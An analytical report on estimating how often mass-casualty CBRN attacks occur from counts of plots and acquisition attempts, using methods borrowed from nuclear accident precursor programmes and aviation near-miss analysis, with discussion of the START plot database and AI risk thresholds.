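# Inferring Rates of Mass-Casualty Attacks from Acquisition Attempts and Other Precursor Events

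## Why analysts count precursors of attacks that rarely happen

Precursor analysis is a way of estimating how often a rare disaster happens from the more common events that come before it. Engineers developed it for industrial accidents, above all in nuclear power and aviation, and terrorism analysts have adapted it to mass-casualty attacks, which are deliberate attacks that kill or injure many people. The attacks considered here involve chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons or materials. Very few have ever happened. Far more often, someone plans one and gives up, the police intervene, or the weapon harms few people or none. Analysts count these cases and estimate how often such a case would end in mass casualties.

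The casualty threshold for a mass-casualty event varies widely. Laws in California and New York on advanced AI systems define a catastrophic risk as one involving death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*). Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, counts only deliberate epidemics that kill more than 10,000 people within three years. Any attack that kills more than 10,000 people also passes the 50-person threshold, so attacks above the lower threshold must be at least as frequent. Comparing two published rates therefore requires checking which threshold each one uses.

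### What a record of zero or one attack can establish

An attack rate is the number of attacks expected per year. The simplest way to estimate it is to divide the number of completed attacks by the number of years observed. This works well for common events such as burglaries, but mass-casualty CBRN attacks are rare. Binder and Ackerman (2023), in *CBRN Terrorism*, put the number of actual uses of CBRN agents by terrorists at over 200, and only a handful of those caused mass casualties. An analyst who studies one type of weapon, or sets a high casualty threshold, soon reaches a count of one or zero.

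Statisticians call the second situation a zero-numerator problem. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* describes it as estimating the probability of an event that could conceivably happen but is missing from the data. One of its examples is an airline that has never had a fatality, whose risk of a crash is still not zero. A common shortcut is the "rule of three", which takes 3/n as a rough upper limit on the risk, at the 95 per cent level, after n observations without the event. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* applies it to 100 patients who came to no harm under a new policy and gets an upper limit of 3 per cent. By the same rule, 30 years without an attack are compatible with a rate of up to 3/30, or one attack a decade.

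The reasoning behind the rule also shows why a record with no attacks reveals little about how low the rate is. If attacks occur independently at a constant rate of λ per year, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−λT). At a rate of 0.1 a year, 30 years without an attack have a probability of about 5 per cent, so such a record is fairly good evidence against rates that high. The probability is 74 per cent at one attack a century and 97 per cent at one a millennium. The record therefore barely helps analysts distinguish between these two rates, although the tenfold difference could easily decide whether an expensive precaution is worth its cost.

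A single attack is too little data to estimate a rate precisely. One attack in 30 years gives a direct estimate of 0.033 a year, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly one attack in 1,200 years to one in five, a range in which the highest rate is about 200 times the lowest. A second attack the following year would nearly double the estimate.

Analysts would rather not wait for more attacks to improve their data. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends using all available information about an event, including evidence from outside a record that contains no occurrences, and then reporting all the remaining uncertainty. For attacks, much of that outside evidence consists of unsuccessful plots.

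### What counts as a precursor

A precursor is an observed event that would have led to the catastrophe if certain further steps had followed. Corcoran (2004), in *Defining and Analyzing Precursors*, similarly defines it as a situation with some but not all of the ingredients of a worse one. Corcoran gives the example of a driver who runs a red light at a busy junction and hits nobody only because no other car is in the way.

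Some definitions of a precursor are broader than others. The National Academy of Engineering's *The Accident Precursors Project* (2004) chose a deliberately broad one for a workshop across several industries, covering any conditions, events and sequences that precede and lead up to accidents. Some organisations, including the US nuclear regulator, use the word only for events above a set level of severity. Analysts who set the threshold too high miss important events, especially kinds that nobody anticipated, while a threshold that is too low overwhelms the system with false alarms. Anyone who counts plots faces the same choice. A broad definition might include both a boast in an online forum and a failed attempt to buy a toxic chemical, which are very different evidence about the danger.

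Analysts began applying accident precursor methods to terrorism early on. Haimes (2004), in *Ensuring Robust Military Operations and Combating Terrorism Using Accident Precursor Concepts*, widened a standard definition of an accident to cover terrorist attacks and proposed tracking terrorist activities as precursors to them. Haimes argued that the initiating causes differ but the consequences for the system under attack can be the same. That is true, but it leaves open whether statistical methods developed for mechanical failures also work for people who plan, hide and learn from failure.

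Precursors are useful to analysts because there are many of them. The National Academy of Engineering notes that precursor data sets are often much richer than accident data sets, so analysing them can reduce uncertainty about how likely an accident is. Corcoran's rule of thumb, based on what he calls anecdotal experience, is that events become roughly ten times as common with each step down in severity. There is no particular reason to expect a factor of ten for terrorist plots, but less severe events also far outnumber the worst ones there. A plot database described by Binder (2025), in *Foundational Datasets*, holds 593 CBRN events by violent non-state actors between 1990 and 2024, compared with the handful that caused mass casualties.

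Larger counts also give much steadier estimates. If an analyst records 300 independent events in 30 years, the yearly rate almost certainly lies between about 9 and 11, a far narrower range than the 200-to-one spread from a single attack. But this precision applies only to the rate of precursors, and people want to know the rate of attacks.

### The basic identity

To get from one to the other, analysts divide the path to an attack into stages. A stage is one step on the way, and the ones used here are intent, acquisition, production, use and mass casualties. A conversion rate is the share of cases reaching one stage that go on to reach the next. The attempt rate is the number of new attempts per year, under a stated definition of an attempt. The attack rate then follows by multiplication:

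attack rate = attempt rate × the conversion rate of each later stage

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that ten groups or individuals a year begin trying to acquire a CBRN weapon or the materials for one, and that each of these counts as an attempt. Three in ten produce a weapon, one in five of those use it, and one use in twenty causes mass casualties.

| Stage reached | Share of the previous stage | Cases per year | Cases expected in 30 years |
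|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition attempt | (starting point) | 10 | 300 |
| Production | 0.3 | 3 | 90 |
| Use | 0.2 | 0.6 | 18 |
| Mass casualties | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.9 |

The result, 10 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.05, is 0.03 attacks a year, or on average one in about 33 years. At that rate the chance of an attack in any given year is about 3 per cent, and there is a 37 per cent chance that 33 years will pass without one.

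Multiplying the rates is an application of the chain rule of probability, as Anterola and colleagues point out for cyberattacks, where they use the same structure. It is valid provided each rate is conditional on success at every earlier stage. The 0.2 in the example must therefore be the share of groups *with a weapon* that use it. Groups that reach production are probably more skilled and more determined than the average plotter, so a figure taken from plotters in general would be wrong, and likely too low. Where there are several kinds of attacker or weapon, with different rates, the analyst calculates a product for each and adds the results.

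The count of attempts and the conversion rates also have to use the same definition of an attempt. Suppose a second analyst includes threats and idle inquiries and so counts 100 attempts a year instead of ten. If none of the extra 90 leads to a weapon, the share that reaches production falls from 0.3 to 0.03 and the estimated attack rate doesn't change. But combining the broad count of 100 with the narrow conversion rate of 0.3 makes the estimate ten times too high. This mistake is easy to make when the two numbers come from different publications.

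The National Academy of Engineering cites the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong, who found that breaking a problem into parts typically produces better judgements than guessing the answer directly when uncertainty is high. Different specialists can each estimate the part they know, using whatever method suits it, and errors in one part may offset errors in another. If each of the three conversion rates in the example could be off by a factor of two, the product could be off by a factor of eight in the worst case, though the typical miss is nearer to a factor of three if the errors are independent. If the errors all lean the same way, for example because every expert has read the same alarming literature, they don't offset each other.

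Careful authors therefore report the result with a credible interval, a range that contains the true value with a stated probability, given the model and the data. If the model is wrong, the true value may lie well outside the interval, however narrow it is.

Righetti's estimate of the yearly probability of an epidemic started by an individual or a group of up to five people shows how wide the uncertainty can be. It combines case studies, comparisons with other fields, forecasts and interviews in a staged model with six parameters. Without help from future AI systems, the central estimate is 0.15 per cent, and the 90 per cent credible interval runs from 0.02 to 1.4 per cent, a 70-fold range. The uncertainty is still large with a staged model, but readers can see which inputs it comes from and dispute them one at a time.

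### Who uses the estimates

Security and public-health bodies have the longest-standing interest. Binder's list of organisations that asked for access to the full plot data includes the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the State Department's office on terrorism with weapons of mass destruction, the Secret Service, Interpol and the World Health Organization. Attack rates help such bodies decide how much to spend on preparedness, and conversion rates help them decide at which stage of a plot to intervene. Binder suggests that a government might prefer not to push plotters away from CBRN weapons, since they may turn to conventional ones and succeed more often. That choice depends almost entirely on how the conversion rates for the two kinds of plot compare.

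Regulators and AI developers became interested in the subject later, because an AI system might raise particular conversion rates. The California and New York laws require companies to mitigate catastrophic risks, so both the companies and the officials who oversee them need a way to judge how large a risk is. Anterola and colleagues propose expected harm as the common measure, which is the number of attempts a year times the probability that an attempt succeeds times the harm per success. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) sorts the possible effects of AI in nearly the same way, into changes in attempt rate, success rate and severity. When Anterola and colleagues applied their measure to biological weapons, they judged the public evidence too limited to support a numerical threshold.

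AI developers also see possible precursors. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in 2026 that it had disrupted several attempts that year by researchers to use its models for biological work that could aid weapons development, and that it had banned accounts, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. Outsiders can't easily tell whether these belong in an attempt rate, because such research can have legitimate purposes and an account ban ends the case before anyone learns what the work would have led to.

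The main alternative to counting precursors is to ask experts how likely an attack is. Righetti cites a 2005 survey, organised by the US senator Richard Lugar, in which experts put the chance of a CBRN attack within five years at 50 per cent. He also notes that two scholars of nuclear terrorism, Matthew Bunn and John Mueller, reached vastly different conclusions from similar models. Past accuracy can do little to settle such disputes, because events this rare provide few chances to test a forecast. A count of several hundred plots seems a more reliable basis for an estimate.

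### Where the information comes from

How much firmer is not obvious, and the invented example shows why. Suppose that 30 years of observation had produced 300 attempts, 90 weapons, 18 uses and one mass-casualty attack, and that an analyst estimated every term of the identity from this one record. The calculation would be

(300/30) × (90/300) × (18/90) × (1/18)

and everything cancels except 1/30. This is the direct count again. The 300 attempts and the 90 weapons have had no effect on the answer. The uncertainty hasn't gone away either; it has moved into the last factor, where one mass-casualty outcome in 18 uses is compatible, at the 95 per cent level, with a conversion rate anywhere from about 0.1 to 27 per cent.

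Precursors can still help when the analyst can estimate the last conversion rate from a wider pool of cases than the record itself, such as attacks in other countries or with related weapons, or from a physical model or expert judgement. They can also give early notice of change. If attempts double from ten to twenty a year, the analyst will notice within a year or two, decades before a count of attacks could show the change, and can double the forecast if the conversion rates have stayed the same. Bier and Yi (1995), in *The performance of precursor-based estimators for rare event frequencies*, start from the view that precursor data can help when accident data are sparse, but they needed a simulation study to find out which of several proposed estimators performed well.

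Each of these gains depends on assumptions that the count of precursors cannot test. The borrowed conversion rate must fit the case at hand and must not have changed, and the recorded plots must resemble the undiscovered ones. When do these assumptions hold well enough for precursors to add information about the attack rate, and when does multiplying a precise count of attempts by a guess only appear to add it?

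## How nuclear regulators and aviation investigators use near misses

Nuclear regulators have detailed models of the plants they oversee, so they can estimate how likely each precursor was to end in disaster without relying on the number of precursors. Aviation investigators have many more near misses to count, but in the United States they have lacked even a standard definition of a close encounter between aircraft.

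### From event report to probability

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) runs the Accident Sequence Precursor programme, which estimates how close events at American nuclear power plants came to damaging a reactor core. The programme grew out of a review of the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 report that calculated the risk of reactor accidents largely from the failure rates of individual components. In 1978 the reviewers recommended that the NRC make more use of operating data and analyse precursors as they appeared (NRC, *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description*, 2024). The NRC set up the programme in 1979 (Reyes, *Status of the Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, 2004). That year a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and the inquiry that followed called for systematic evaluation of operating experience across the industry.

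Federal rules require nuclear plant owners to file event reports. Contractors at the Idaho National Laboratory check each report against a list of criteria, such as an emergency shutdown with complications, a loss of power from the grid or the failure of a safety system. They screen out the reports that meet none of the criteria, about 85 per cent of the total. An analyst reviews the rest, often with a simple calculation that uses worst-case assumptions, and analyses in detail only the events that still look serious.

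The NRC publishes the results every year and released the *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* (2026) in June 2026. The *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) covers 165 event reports. The first screening removed 141 of them, and analysts found nine precursors among the other 24. A tenth precursor came from an inspection finding about a failed emergency generator at the Waterford plant in Louisiana, for which the owner had filed no report.

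For the detailed analysis, the NRC has a computer model of each plant, built around a set of event trees. An event tree starts from a disturbance, such as a loss of grid power, and branches at each safety function according to whether it works or fails. Some paths end with a stable reactor and others with a damaged core. The analyst marks the equipment that failed in the actual event as failed, then uses the model to calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would also have failed and the core would have been damaged. This is called the conditional core damage probability.

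The analyst assigns equipment that worked during the event its ordinary chance of failing, because it could have failed. An event that did no harm can therefore have a calculated risk well above zero. The analyst first calculates the risk without any intervention by the plant's crew, then accounts for actions the crew could have taken to restore or replace the failed equipment. A second analyst checks the work, and if the event qualifies as a precursor, the plant's owner has 30 days to comment.

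Some precursors involve no disturbance at all. An inspector may find, for example, that a backup generator could not have started at any time in the past three months. Here the NRC calculates the increase in the probability of core damage over the period of the fault, which is roughly

increase = (yearly rate with the fault − normal yearly rate) × years the fault lasted

In a hypothetical example, a fault that raises the rate from 1 in 100,000 a year to 5 in 100,000 a year for three months adds a probability of 1 in 100,000.

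An event normally counts as a precursor if either measure reaches 1 in a million. The NRC calls it important at 1 in 10,000 and significant at 1 in 1,000, and reports significant precursors to Congress. At some plants the test is stricter for disturbances, and the cut-off is the risk from a standard reference event, a permanent loss of the systems that normally carry heat away from the reactor. In March 2024 a transformer fire at Waterford caused an automatic shutdown. The core damage probability was 6 in a million, below the plant's cut-off for disturbances of 18 in a million, so the fire was not a precursor. A generator fault with the same calculated risk would have been one, because the usual cut-off of 1 in a million would have applied.

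### The 1985 event at Davis-Besse

On 9 June 1985 the reactor at Davis-Besse in Ohio was running at 90 per cent power when it shut down, with one of its two main feedwater pumps tripped and the other unavailable. These pumps supply water to the steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor. A core keeps producing heat after shutdown, so the plant needed another way to remove it. The NRC's short account of the event can be laid out as the following event tree.

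| Safety function | What happened | What could have made it worse |
|---|---|---|
| Main feedwater | Lost | Nothing further: it had already failed |
| Emergency feedwater | Operators shut it off from both steam generators by mistake, then restored it by hand | The crew could have restored it too late |
| Relief valve on the reactor's cooling system | Opened three times and did not close again at the proper pressure; operators closed the block valves behind it | The block valves could have stayed open and let coolant escape |
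| High-pressure injection of water into the reactor | Operators used one pump | The pump could have failed |

The NRC put the conditional core damage probability at 1 in 100, ten times the threshold for a significant precursor. In an invented example, a 1 in 20 chance that the crew would restore feedwater too late, multiplied by a 1 in 5 chance that injection would then fail to cool the core, gives a 1 in 100 chance of core damage by that path. The real model adds the probabilities of many paths, including those in which the relief valve stays open.

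The risk estimate for Davis-Besse depended heavily on what the crew might have done, and the same is true of the most dangerous events. In 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama damaged the cables for all of one reactor's emergency cooling equipment. Workers kept both running reactors cool with improvised power connections and pumps never intended for emergencies. Lochbaum (2015), in *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors*, reports that the NRC later put the chance of core damage from such a fire at 39 per cent. Equipment tests can't measure how often improvisation fails, so analysts have to rely on a model of human error or on expert judgement.

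### Adding up the probabilities

One analysis gives the risk of one event. To estimate how often core damage occurs across all reactors, analysts add up the conditional probabilities and divide by the years of operation:

core damage frequency ≈ (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / T

Each p is the conditional core damage probability of one observed precursor, and T is the total number of reactor-years, meaning years of operation summed across all reactors.

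*Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) derives the formula from the expected number of accidents. In theory, that number is the sum, over every possible chain of events, of the chance that the chain starts multiplied by the chance that it then ends in core damage. Nobody knows all the chances of starting, so the estimator replaces each one with the number of times the chain has started in the record, which is zero for chains that have never started. The estimator closely resembles the identity for attacks, except that each case has its own probability of leading to disaster instead of a shared conversion rate.

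Precursors can give a narrower estimate than a direct count of accidents, and can do so for a specific group of plants. Wheatley and colleagues count five core damage accidents in about 15,000 reactor-years worldwide: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That gives a rate of 3.3 per 10,000 reactor-years for old and new plants combined, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 1 to 10. For American plants since 1980, which have had no such accident, the precursor estimate is 0.6 per 10,000 reactor-years, with an 80 per cent range from 0.4 to 0.8.

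If the plant models are wrong, that range is too narrow. The number of precursors can also overstate how much evidence there is, because a few severe ones make up most of the total risk. Hunter lists 74 precursors in the ten years to 2024, and two of them, both losses of grid power, account for about 65 per cent of the total. If those two were about equally severe, and the other 72 about equally minor, the statistical uncertainty in the total would be the same as for a direct count of roughly five accidents, which is still much better than having none to count.

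Double counting is a more basic fault, and Reyes gives it as one reason the sum can overestimate the core damage frequency. It happens when analysts score events at different points along the same chain. Suppose a first failure occurs 100 times, a second failure follows in a tenth of those cases, and core damage follows in a tenth of the cases with both failures. The expected number of accidents is 100 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one. Scoring each event by the furthest point it reached gives a different answer.

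| Furthest point reached | Events | Probability given to each | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| First failure | 90 | 0.01 | 0.9 |
| Second failure | 9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Core damage | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Total | 100 | | 2.8 |

The total is almost three times too high. The scores for the 90 lesser events already include the chance that the second failure would follow, and the scores for the ten events in which it did follow count that chance again. Scoring all 100 events at the first failure gives the right total, as does scoring only the ten that reached the second. An analyst would make the same mistake by giving every terrorist plot a probability based on the furthest stage it reached and adding up the probabilities.

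Wheatley and colleagues raise a version of this problem for Three Mile Island, to which the NRC gave a probability of 1 because the core was damaged. They think a value of 1 leads to over-counting, because the relief valve that stuck open might have closed, and then there would have been no accident. The choice of value matters because this one event supplies nearly half of their estimate for the whole American record.

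Related events are a further problem because the usual error calculation treats precursors as independent. In August 2003, one blackout in the north-eastern United States cut grid power to nine plants and produced eight potential precursors. Reyes found a statistically significant rise in precursors of this kind between 1993 and 2004, but the rise disappeared when he excluded the blackout. In the combined estimate by Wheatley and colleagues for Japan, South Korea and India, about 90 per cent of the core damage frequency comes from seven reactors struck by a single earthquake and tsunami in 2011.

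The estimate also depends on the plant models. According to Reyes, about 20 per cent of the precursors between 1994 and 2002 involved a disturbance or a type of failure that the plant's risk model did not explicitly include. Wheatley and colleagues cite 30 per cent for the NRC's own models between 2000 and 2010. The analyst can add a missing failure once it has happened, but the probabilities of all the other events still come from models with similar gaps. The estimate is also lower because the sum excludes events below the threshold and because, for many years, the models mostly left out fires, floods and earthquakes.

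Reyes found that the sum for 1993 to 2002 was within a factor of ten of the core damage frequencies that plant owners had calculated from their models. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because, although the frequency of disturbances came from experience, the chance that the remaining safeguards would fail came from models much like the owners'. The NRC has therefore used the sum mainly to track trends and has been cautious about treating it as an absolute rate.

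The later accident record provides a rough test of the early estimates. Wheatley and colleagues cite an NRC figure of 2.3 core damage accidents per 1,000 reactor-years for 1969 to 1979. Their data include about 860 American reactor-years before 1980, and at that rate about two accidents would be expected. One occurred, which is compatible with the estimate but also with a rate several times lower. About eight accidents would be expected at the same rate in the 3,440 reactor-years that followed, but none occurred. The chance of that is less than 1 in 2,000, so either the early figure was much too high or the plants became much safer. Wheatley and colleagues favour the view that the plants became safer. They estimate that the accident rate fell by two orders of magnitude because of new equipment and lessons from Three Mile Island. Both explanations may be partly true, and the accident record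 isn't enough to determine how much each contributed.

Bayesian methods avoid double counting by using events to update the probability at each branch of the tree, instead of adding up scores. The analyst starts with a distribution for, say, the chance that a pump fails when needed, then updates it with every recorded success and failure, counting each once. If the earlier evidence is equivalent to one failure in 100 attempts, and the plant then records two failures in 50, the new estimate is (1 + 2)/(100 + 50), or 2 per cent. The analyst then multiplies the updated distributions along the tree, which carries the uncertainty at every branch through to the final figure.

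The NRC has adopted part of this approach. Its analysts adjust industry-wide failure data to each plant's experience and carry the uncertainty through the model. Reyes dates this practice to the analyses of events at the D.C. Cook and Point Beach plants in 2001 and 2002. But when a branch has few or no recorded attempts, the estimate still depends mostly on the starting assumption.

Lochbaum, who wrote about nuclear safety for the Union of Concerned Scientists, doubted that the programme was worth the effort. He argued that by the time an analysis is complete, the plant and the rest of the industry have usually identified the repairs they need. That is a fair complaint about a programme meant to prevent accidents, but it matters less for estimating a rate, because an analysis that arrives a year late is still useful for that purpose.

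### Close encounters over the Potomac

On 29 January 2025 an airliner approaching Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport collided with a US Army helicopter over the Potomac River, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American aviation accidents, then reviewed records of earlier encounters near the airport. It found 15,214 between October 2021 and December 2024 in which an airliner and a helicopter came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other (The Aviationist, *NTSB Issues Preliminary Report on Potomac River Mid-Air Collision*, 2025). In 85 of these, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. Airlines made 944,179 flights into or out of the airport in the same period, so there were about 16 encounters per 1,000 flights.

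Other records gave very different counts. Price (2026) compared several of them for the NTSB in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*. The figures below cover somewhat different periods, and the figure for 85 encounters is that count divided by 39 months.

| Measure | Number per month |
|---|---|
| Within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | 390 |
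| Within 1,000 feet | 65.6 |
| Automatic cockpit instructions to climb or descend | 15 |
| Within 500 feet | 5.6 |
| Within 1,500 feet sideways and 200 feet vertically | 2.2 |
| Close calls that people reported | about 1.5 |

The highest count is about 260 times the lowest. All the counts are valid, but each would need its own conversion rate. The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* recommends that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, create an objective definition of close encounters and a public database of them.

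A better definition alone would not give the rate of collisions. By the end of 2024, the record covered 39 months, with 15,214 encounters and no collision. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/15,214, or about 1 in 5,000, on the chance that an encounter ends in a collision. At about 4,700 encounters a year, that allows up to 0.9 collisions a year. Applying the rule directly to the 3.25 years without a collision gives the same limit, 3/3.25, because the number of encounters cancels out, as the number of invented plots did.

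To go further, the analyst would need independent evidence about what usually prevents an encounter from becoming a collision. The air traffic system near the airport relied heavily on pilots to see and avoid each other, and Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, cites a model, based on flight tests, of how soon pilots spot another aircraft. When two aircraft are closing at 120 knots in daylight, the chance that a pilot has seen the other one reaches 85 per cent only 12 seconds before impact. An analyst could combine this figure with similar ones for controllers and cockpit alarms, much as a nuclear analyst works through an event tree.

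These safeguards did not fail independently, and their reliability changed over time. Helicopter crews could pass through more quickly if they told the controller that they had an airliner in sight and would keep clear of it. An Army instructor told investigators that he sometimes responded to traffic advisories before he had seen the aircraft, if he knew it was far away. Controllers assumed that crews who reported an airliner in sight could see the right one. Homendy calls this pattern "normalization of deviance", a gradual drift away from the rules when breaking them has no bad consequences. Thousands of harmless encounters could therefore make the arrangement look safe while it was becoming less safe, and a conversion rate estimated from the earlier years would have been too low for the later ones.

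Pooling all encounters may also have hidden a difference between runways. The airliner was landing on runway 33, which took only about 4 per cent of arrivals between 2018 and 2024, so an average over all runways would have shown little about the risk there. The approach path to runway 33 crossed close to the helicopter route, and an Army instructor testified that pilots found it much harder to keep sight of an aircraft circling to that runway than of one on the usual approach.

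Investigators have used near-miss counts mainly to show that the danger was visible in advance. The NTSB included the FAA's failure to review available data in the probable cause of the midair collision over the Potomac River. In *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*, it adds that the agency did not sufficiently analyse the repeated encounters or act on them in time. A cluster of near misses can justify moving a helicopter route even if nobody can calculate the chance of a crash. Weighing the benefits of a costly measure against its price is harder because it requires an estimate of that chance.

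Homendy cites research estimating that 81 to 87 per cent of collision alerts in control rooms are a nuisance, and warns that so many can dull the response to a real one. In the half hour before the collision, the alert could be heard in the background of 18 of the controller's transmissions.

### Whether minor accidents predict major ones

If serious accidents always made up the same share of all accidents, analysts could estimate their number without event trees by multiplying the number of minor accidents by a constant. The best-known version of this idea is the accident pyramid of Herbert Heinrich, an American insurance engineer who proposed in 1931 that there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury for every major injury. Corcoran's rule of thumb, a factor of ten for each step in severity, also assumes a fixed ratio.

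Some data come close to it. Airliners had an average of 110.2 accidents a year from 2020 to 2024, of which 11.8 were fatal, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026). That is about nine accidents for every fatal one. Near Washington, there were about 180 wider encounters for each of the 85 closest, but investigators chose the distances that define those two categories, and other distances would give a different ratio.

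The nuclear record allows a better test because each step on its severity scale is a factor of ten. Lochbaum lists 166 events between 1969 and 2005 with a core damage probability above 1 in 10,000. Of these, 26 were above 1 in 1,000, five above 1 in 100 and three above 1 in 10. The ratios between successive levels are about 6.4, 5.2 and 1.7, but the last two are very uncertain because they rest on so few events. Lochbaum's totals for milder events are less reliable. He gives 262 precursors in all, whereas Reyes counts more than 600 in the programme's database by 2004.

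Changes over time are stronger evidence against a fixed ratio. Reyes tracked how often precursors of different severity occurred between 1993 and 2002. The mildest, with a probability of core damage between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000, became more common. Those one level up became less common, and both changes were statistically significant. The next level also fell, though not quite significantly, while the most severe showed no trend. An analyst who assumed a fixed ratio and watched only the mildest events would have concluded that the danger of core damage was growing.

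A change in the mix of events explains part of this. The number of precursors that began with a disturbance fell by a factor of seven over the decade, while the number that consisted only of a hidden fault doubled. Tests and inspections uncover many hidden faults, so that increase may partly reflect better testing and inspection.

Changes in reporting rules can shift the ratio even further. Plant owners filed 3,861 event reports in 1981 and 372 in 2001, a drop Lochbaum attributes mainly to rule changes that exempted minor events. Precursors made up 0.42 per cent of the events the NRC examined between 1969 and 2005, and 3.7 per cent in the 2013 fiscal year. Lochbaum attributes this ninefold rise largely to the drop in reports rather than to greater danger.

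A ratio of minor to major accidents is an average conversion rate. It stays constant only if the causes of minor accidents, the safeguards that stop them from getting worse and the rules for counting them all stay the same. That assumption may be reasonable for one factory over a few years, but it failed within a decade in one of the world's most closely documented industries.

### When the method works

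Precursor analysis works best on a system with a known design. Engineers know what every pump and valve in a reactor is for, and can trace what happens if one fails. Wheatley and colleagues report that the risk model for the Leibstadt plant in Switzerland has more than 21,000 basic events, including equipment failures and human errors, and over 10,000 pages of documentation. They also argue that most existing reactors share a limited number of designs, so engineers can learn about one plant from experience at others. Terrorist groups have no common design, and an analyst usually has to reconstruct even the stages of a plot after the event.

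Using precursors also depends on the people who see them reporting them. American nuclear plants must do so by law, although generally not when only one of several parallel safety systems fails. The Army relied partly on voluntary reports, and Price found that its safety system recorded no near misses by its helicopters near the Washington airport, even though they had been involved in some. People plotting attacks have strong reasons to keep their failures secret, and a law could not make them report those failures.

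Inferring an accident rate from near misses also requires an estimate of how likely the remaining steps are. This is the main difference between the nuclear and aviation examples. The NRC could estimate a 1 in 100 chance that the Davis-Besse event would lead to a serious accident, without waiting for 100 similar events, because it had failure data for the remaining safeguards and a model of how they worked together. Investigators near Washington had records of thousands of encounters between aircraft, but no comparable estimate of the chance that each would end in a collision. An analyst studying a plot that stopped at acquisition is in a similar position to the Washington investigators, unless there is good evidence about production, use and casualties.

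Finally, the method assumes that nobody is trying to cause the accident. Attackers, unlike wear, bad weather or mistakes, can target the weakest safeguard. They can also learn from failed plots and change their methods, which may change the conversion rates. Even in aviation, where nobody wanted a collision, people's habits changed the odds of one. The NRC leaves security-related event reports out of the precursor programme, so its long record contains almost no evidence about how the method performs against deliberate attack.

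## Recording plots by the stage they reached

Terrorism analysts have no equivalent of the event reports that American nuclear plant owners must file. They reconstruct plots from news stories, court records and official statements, usually after the police have made an arrest or a weapon has hurt someone. The National Consortium for the Study of Terrorism and Responses to Terrorism (START), a research centre at the University of Maryland, maintains what it describes as the largest public databases of ideologically motivated CBRN events and of the people behind them. Its main database, which contains 593 events, is the closest equivalent to the record of precursors at nuclear plants.

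### From a news story to a database entry

The main database includes an event only if it was deliberate, it involved violence (including property damage) or a plan or threat of violence, and the people responsible operated independently of any state. A group that gets training or materials from a government still counts as independent, as long as the government does not direct its operations. The database excludes purely criminal cases, but Binder notes that the coders keep some events with a suspected criminal motive if the target or circumstances suggest ideology, and 43 of the 593 events are labeled "criminal".

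The coders fill in 106 variables for each event, including the place, the weapon, the type of perpetrator and the casualties. If plotters wanted one agent and obtained another, the coders enter the one they wanted, so the totals by weapon include some agents the plotters never obtained.

How far a plot got is the most important variable for estimating conversion rates. *A Global Picture of Non-State Actors and CBRN* (Ackerman, Binder and Iarocci, 2014) describes three levels. "Plot or pursuit" ranges from a group discussing the possibility of a CBRN weapon to a failed attempt to acquire one. "Possession" means that the plotters obtained an agent but did not use it. Any use counts as an "attack", and the coders presume that attackers completed the lower levels first.

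Each event appears only once, at the highest level it reached. Between 1990 and 2013 the United States had 88 events, of which 35 stopped at plot or pursuit, six stopped at possession and 47 were attacks. Plotters therefore obtained an agent in 53 events, the six that stopped at possession plus the 47 attacks. Counting only the six would understate successful acquisitions by a factor of nearly nine.

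The three levels are coarser than the five stages from intent to mass casualties. One level includes both people who only talked and people who tried to buy a toxic chemical and failed. Production has no level of its own, partly because a finished weapon can be very crude. These totals are not detailed enough to estimate separate conversion rates for acquisition and production.

*Pick Your POICN* (Binder and Ackerman, 2019) introduced the method of validating incidents and an earlier version of the database, which had 517 events up to 2017. Binder and Ackerman argue that most earlier research on CBRN terrorism relied on theory or a few prominent cases because there was no comprehensive set of events. START uses only public sources, not restricted government documents or interviews with investigators. Outsiders can therefore check an entry, but agreement between several newspapers may be weak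 evidence because reporters often depend on the same officials.

A plot can also become public years later, and START's researchers have searched back to January 2000 for cases they had missed. Totals for past years therefore keep changing, and two publications can give different figures for the same period without either being wrong. START's *Violent Non-State Actor CBRN Event Database Search* gives the public access to some of the variables, and researchers can ask for the full data.

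An event is not always a separate plot. In 1998 the Chinese government reported 22 events by a single group, and the database contains only two other events for China. In Sydney in 2017, a cell directed by Islamic State planned a chemical attack, switched to a plan to bomb an aircraft, and returned to chemicals when the bomb plot failed. The authorities then stopped the second chemical plot. An analyst could score the chemical plots as one abandoned attempt and one interdicted attempt, or as a single attempt with an interruption. Related events, like the eight nuclear precursors from one blackout, contain less information than the same number of independent events.

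### What the 593 events were

Most events involved chemicals. The counts below come from Binder's percentages, and they add up to more than 593 because some plotters considered more than one type of weapon. In 51 events, plotters explored both chemical and biological agents.

| Weapon | Events | Attacks or attempted attacks | Share that reached attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 456 | 237 | 52% |
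| Biological | 132 | 28 | 21% |
| Radiological | 57 | 5 to 10 | 9 to 18% |
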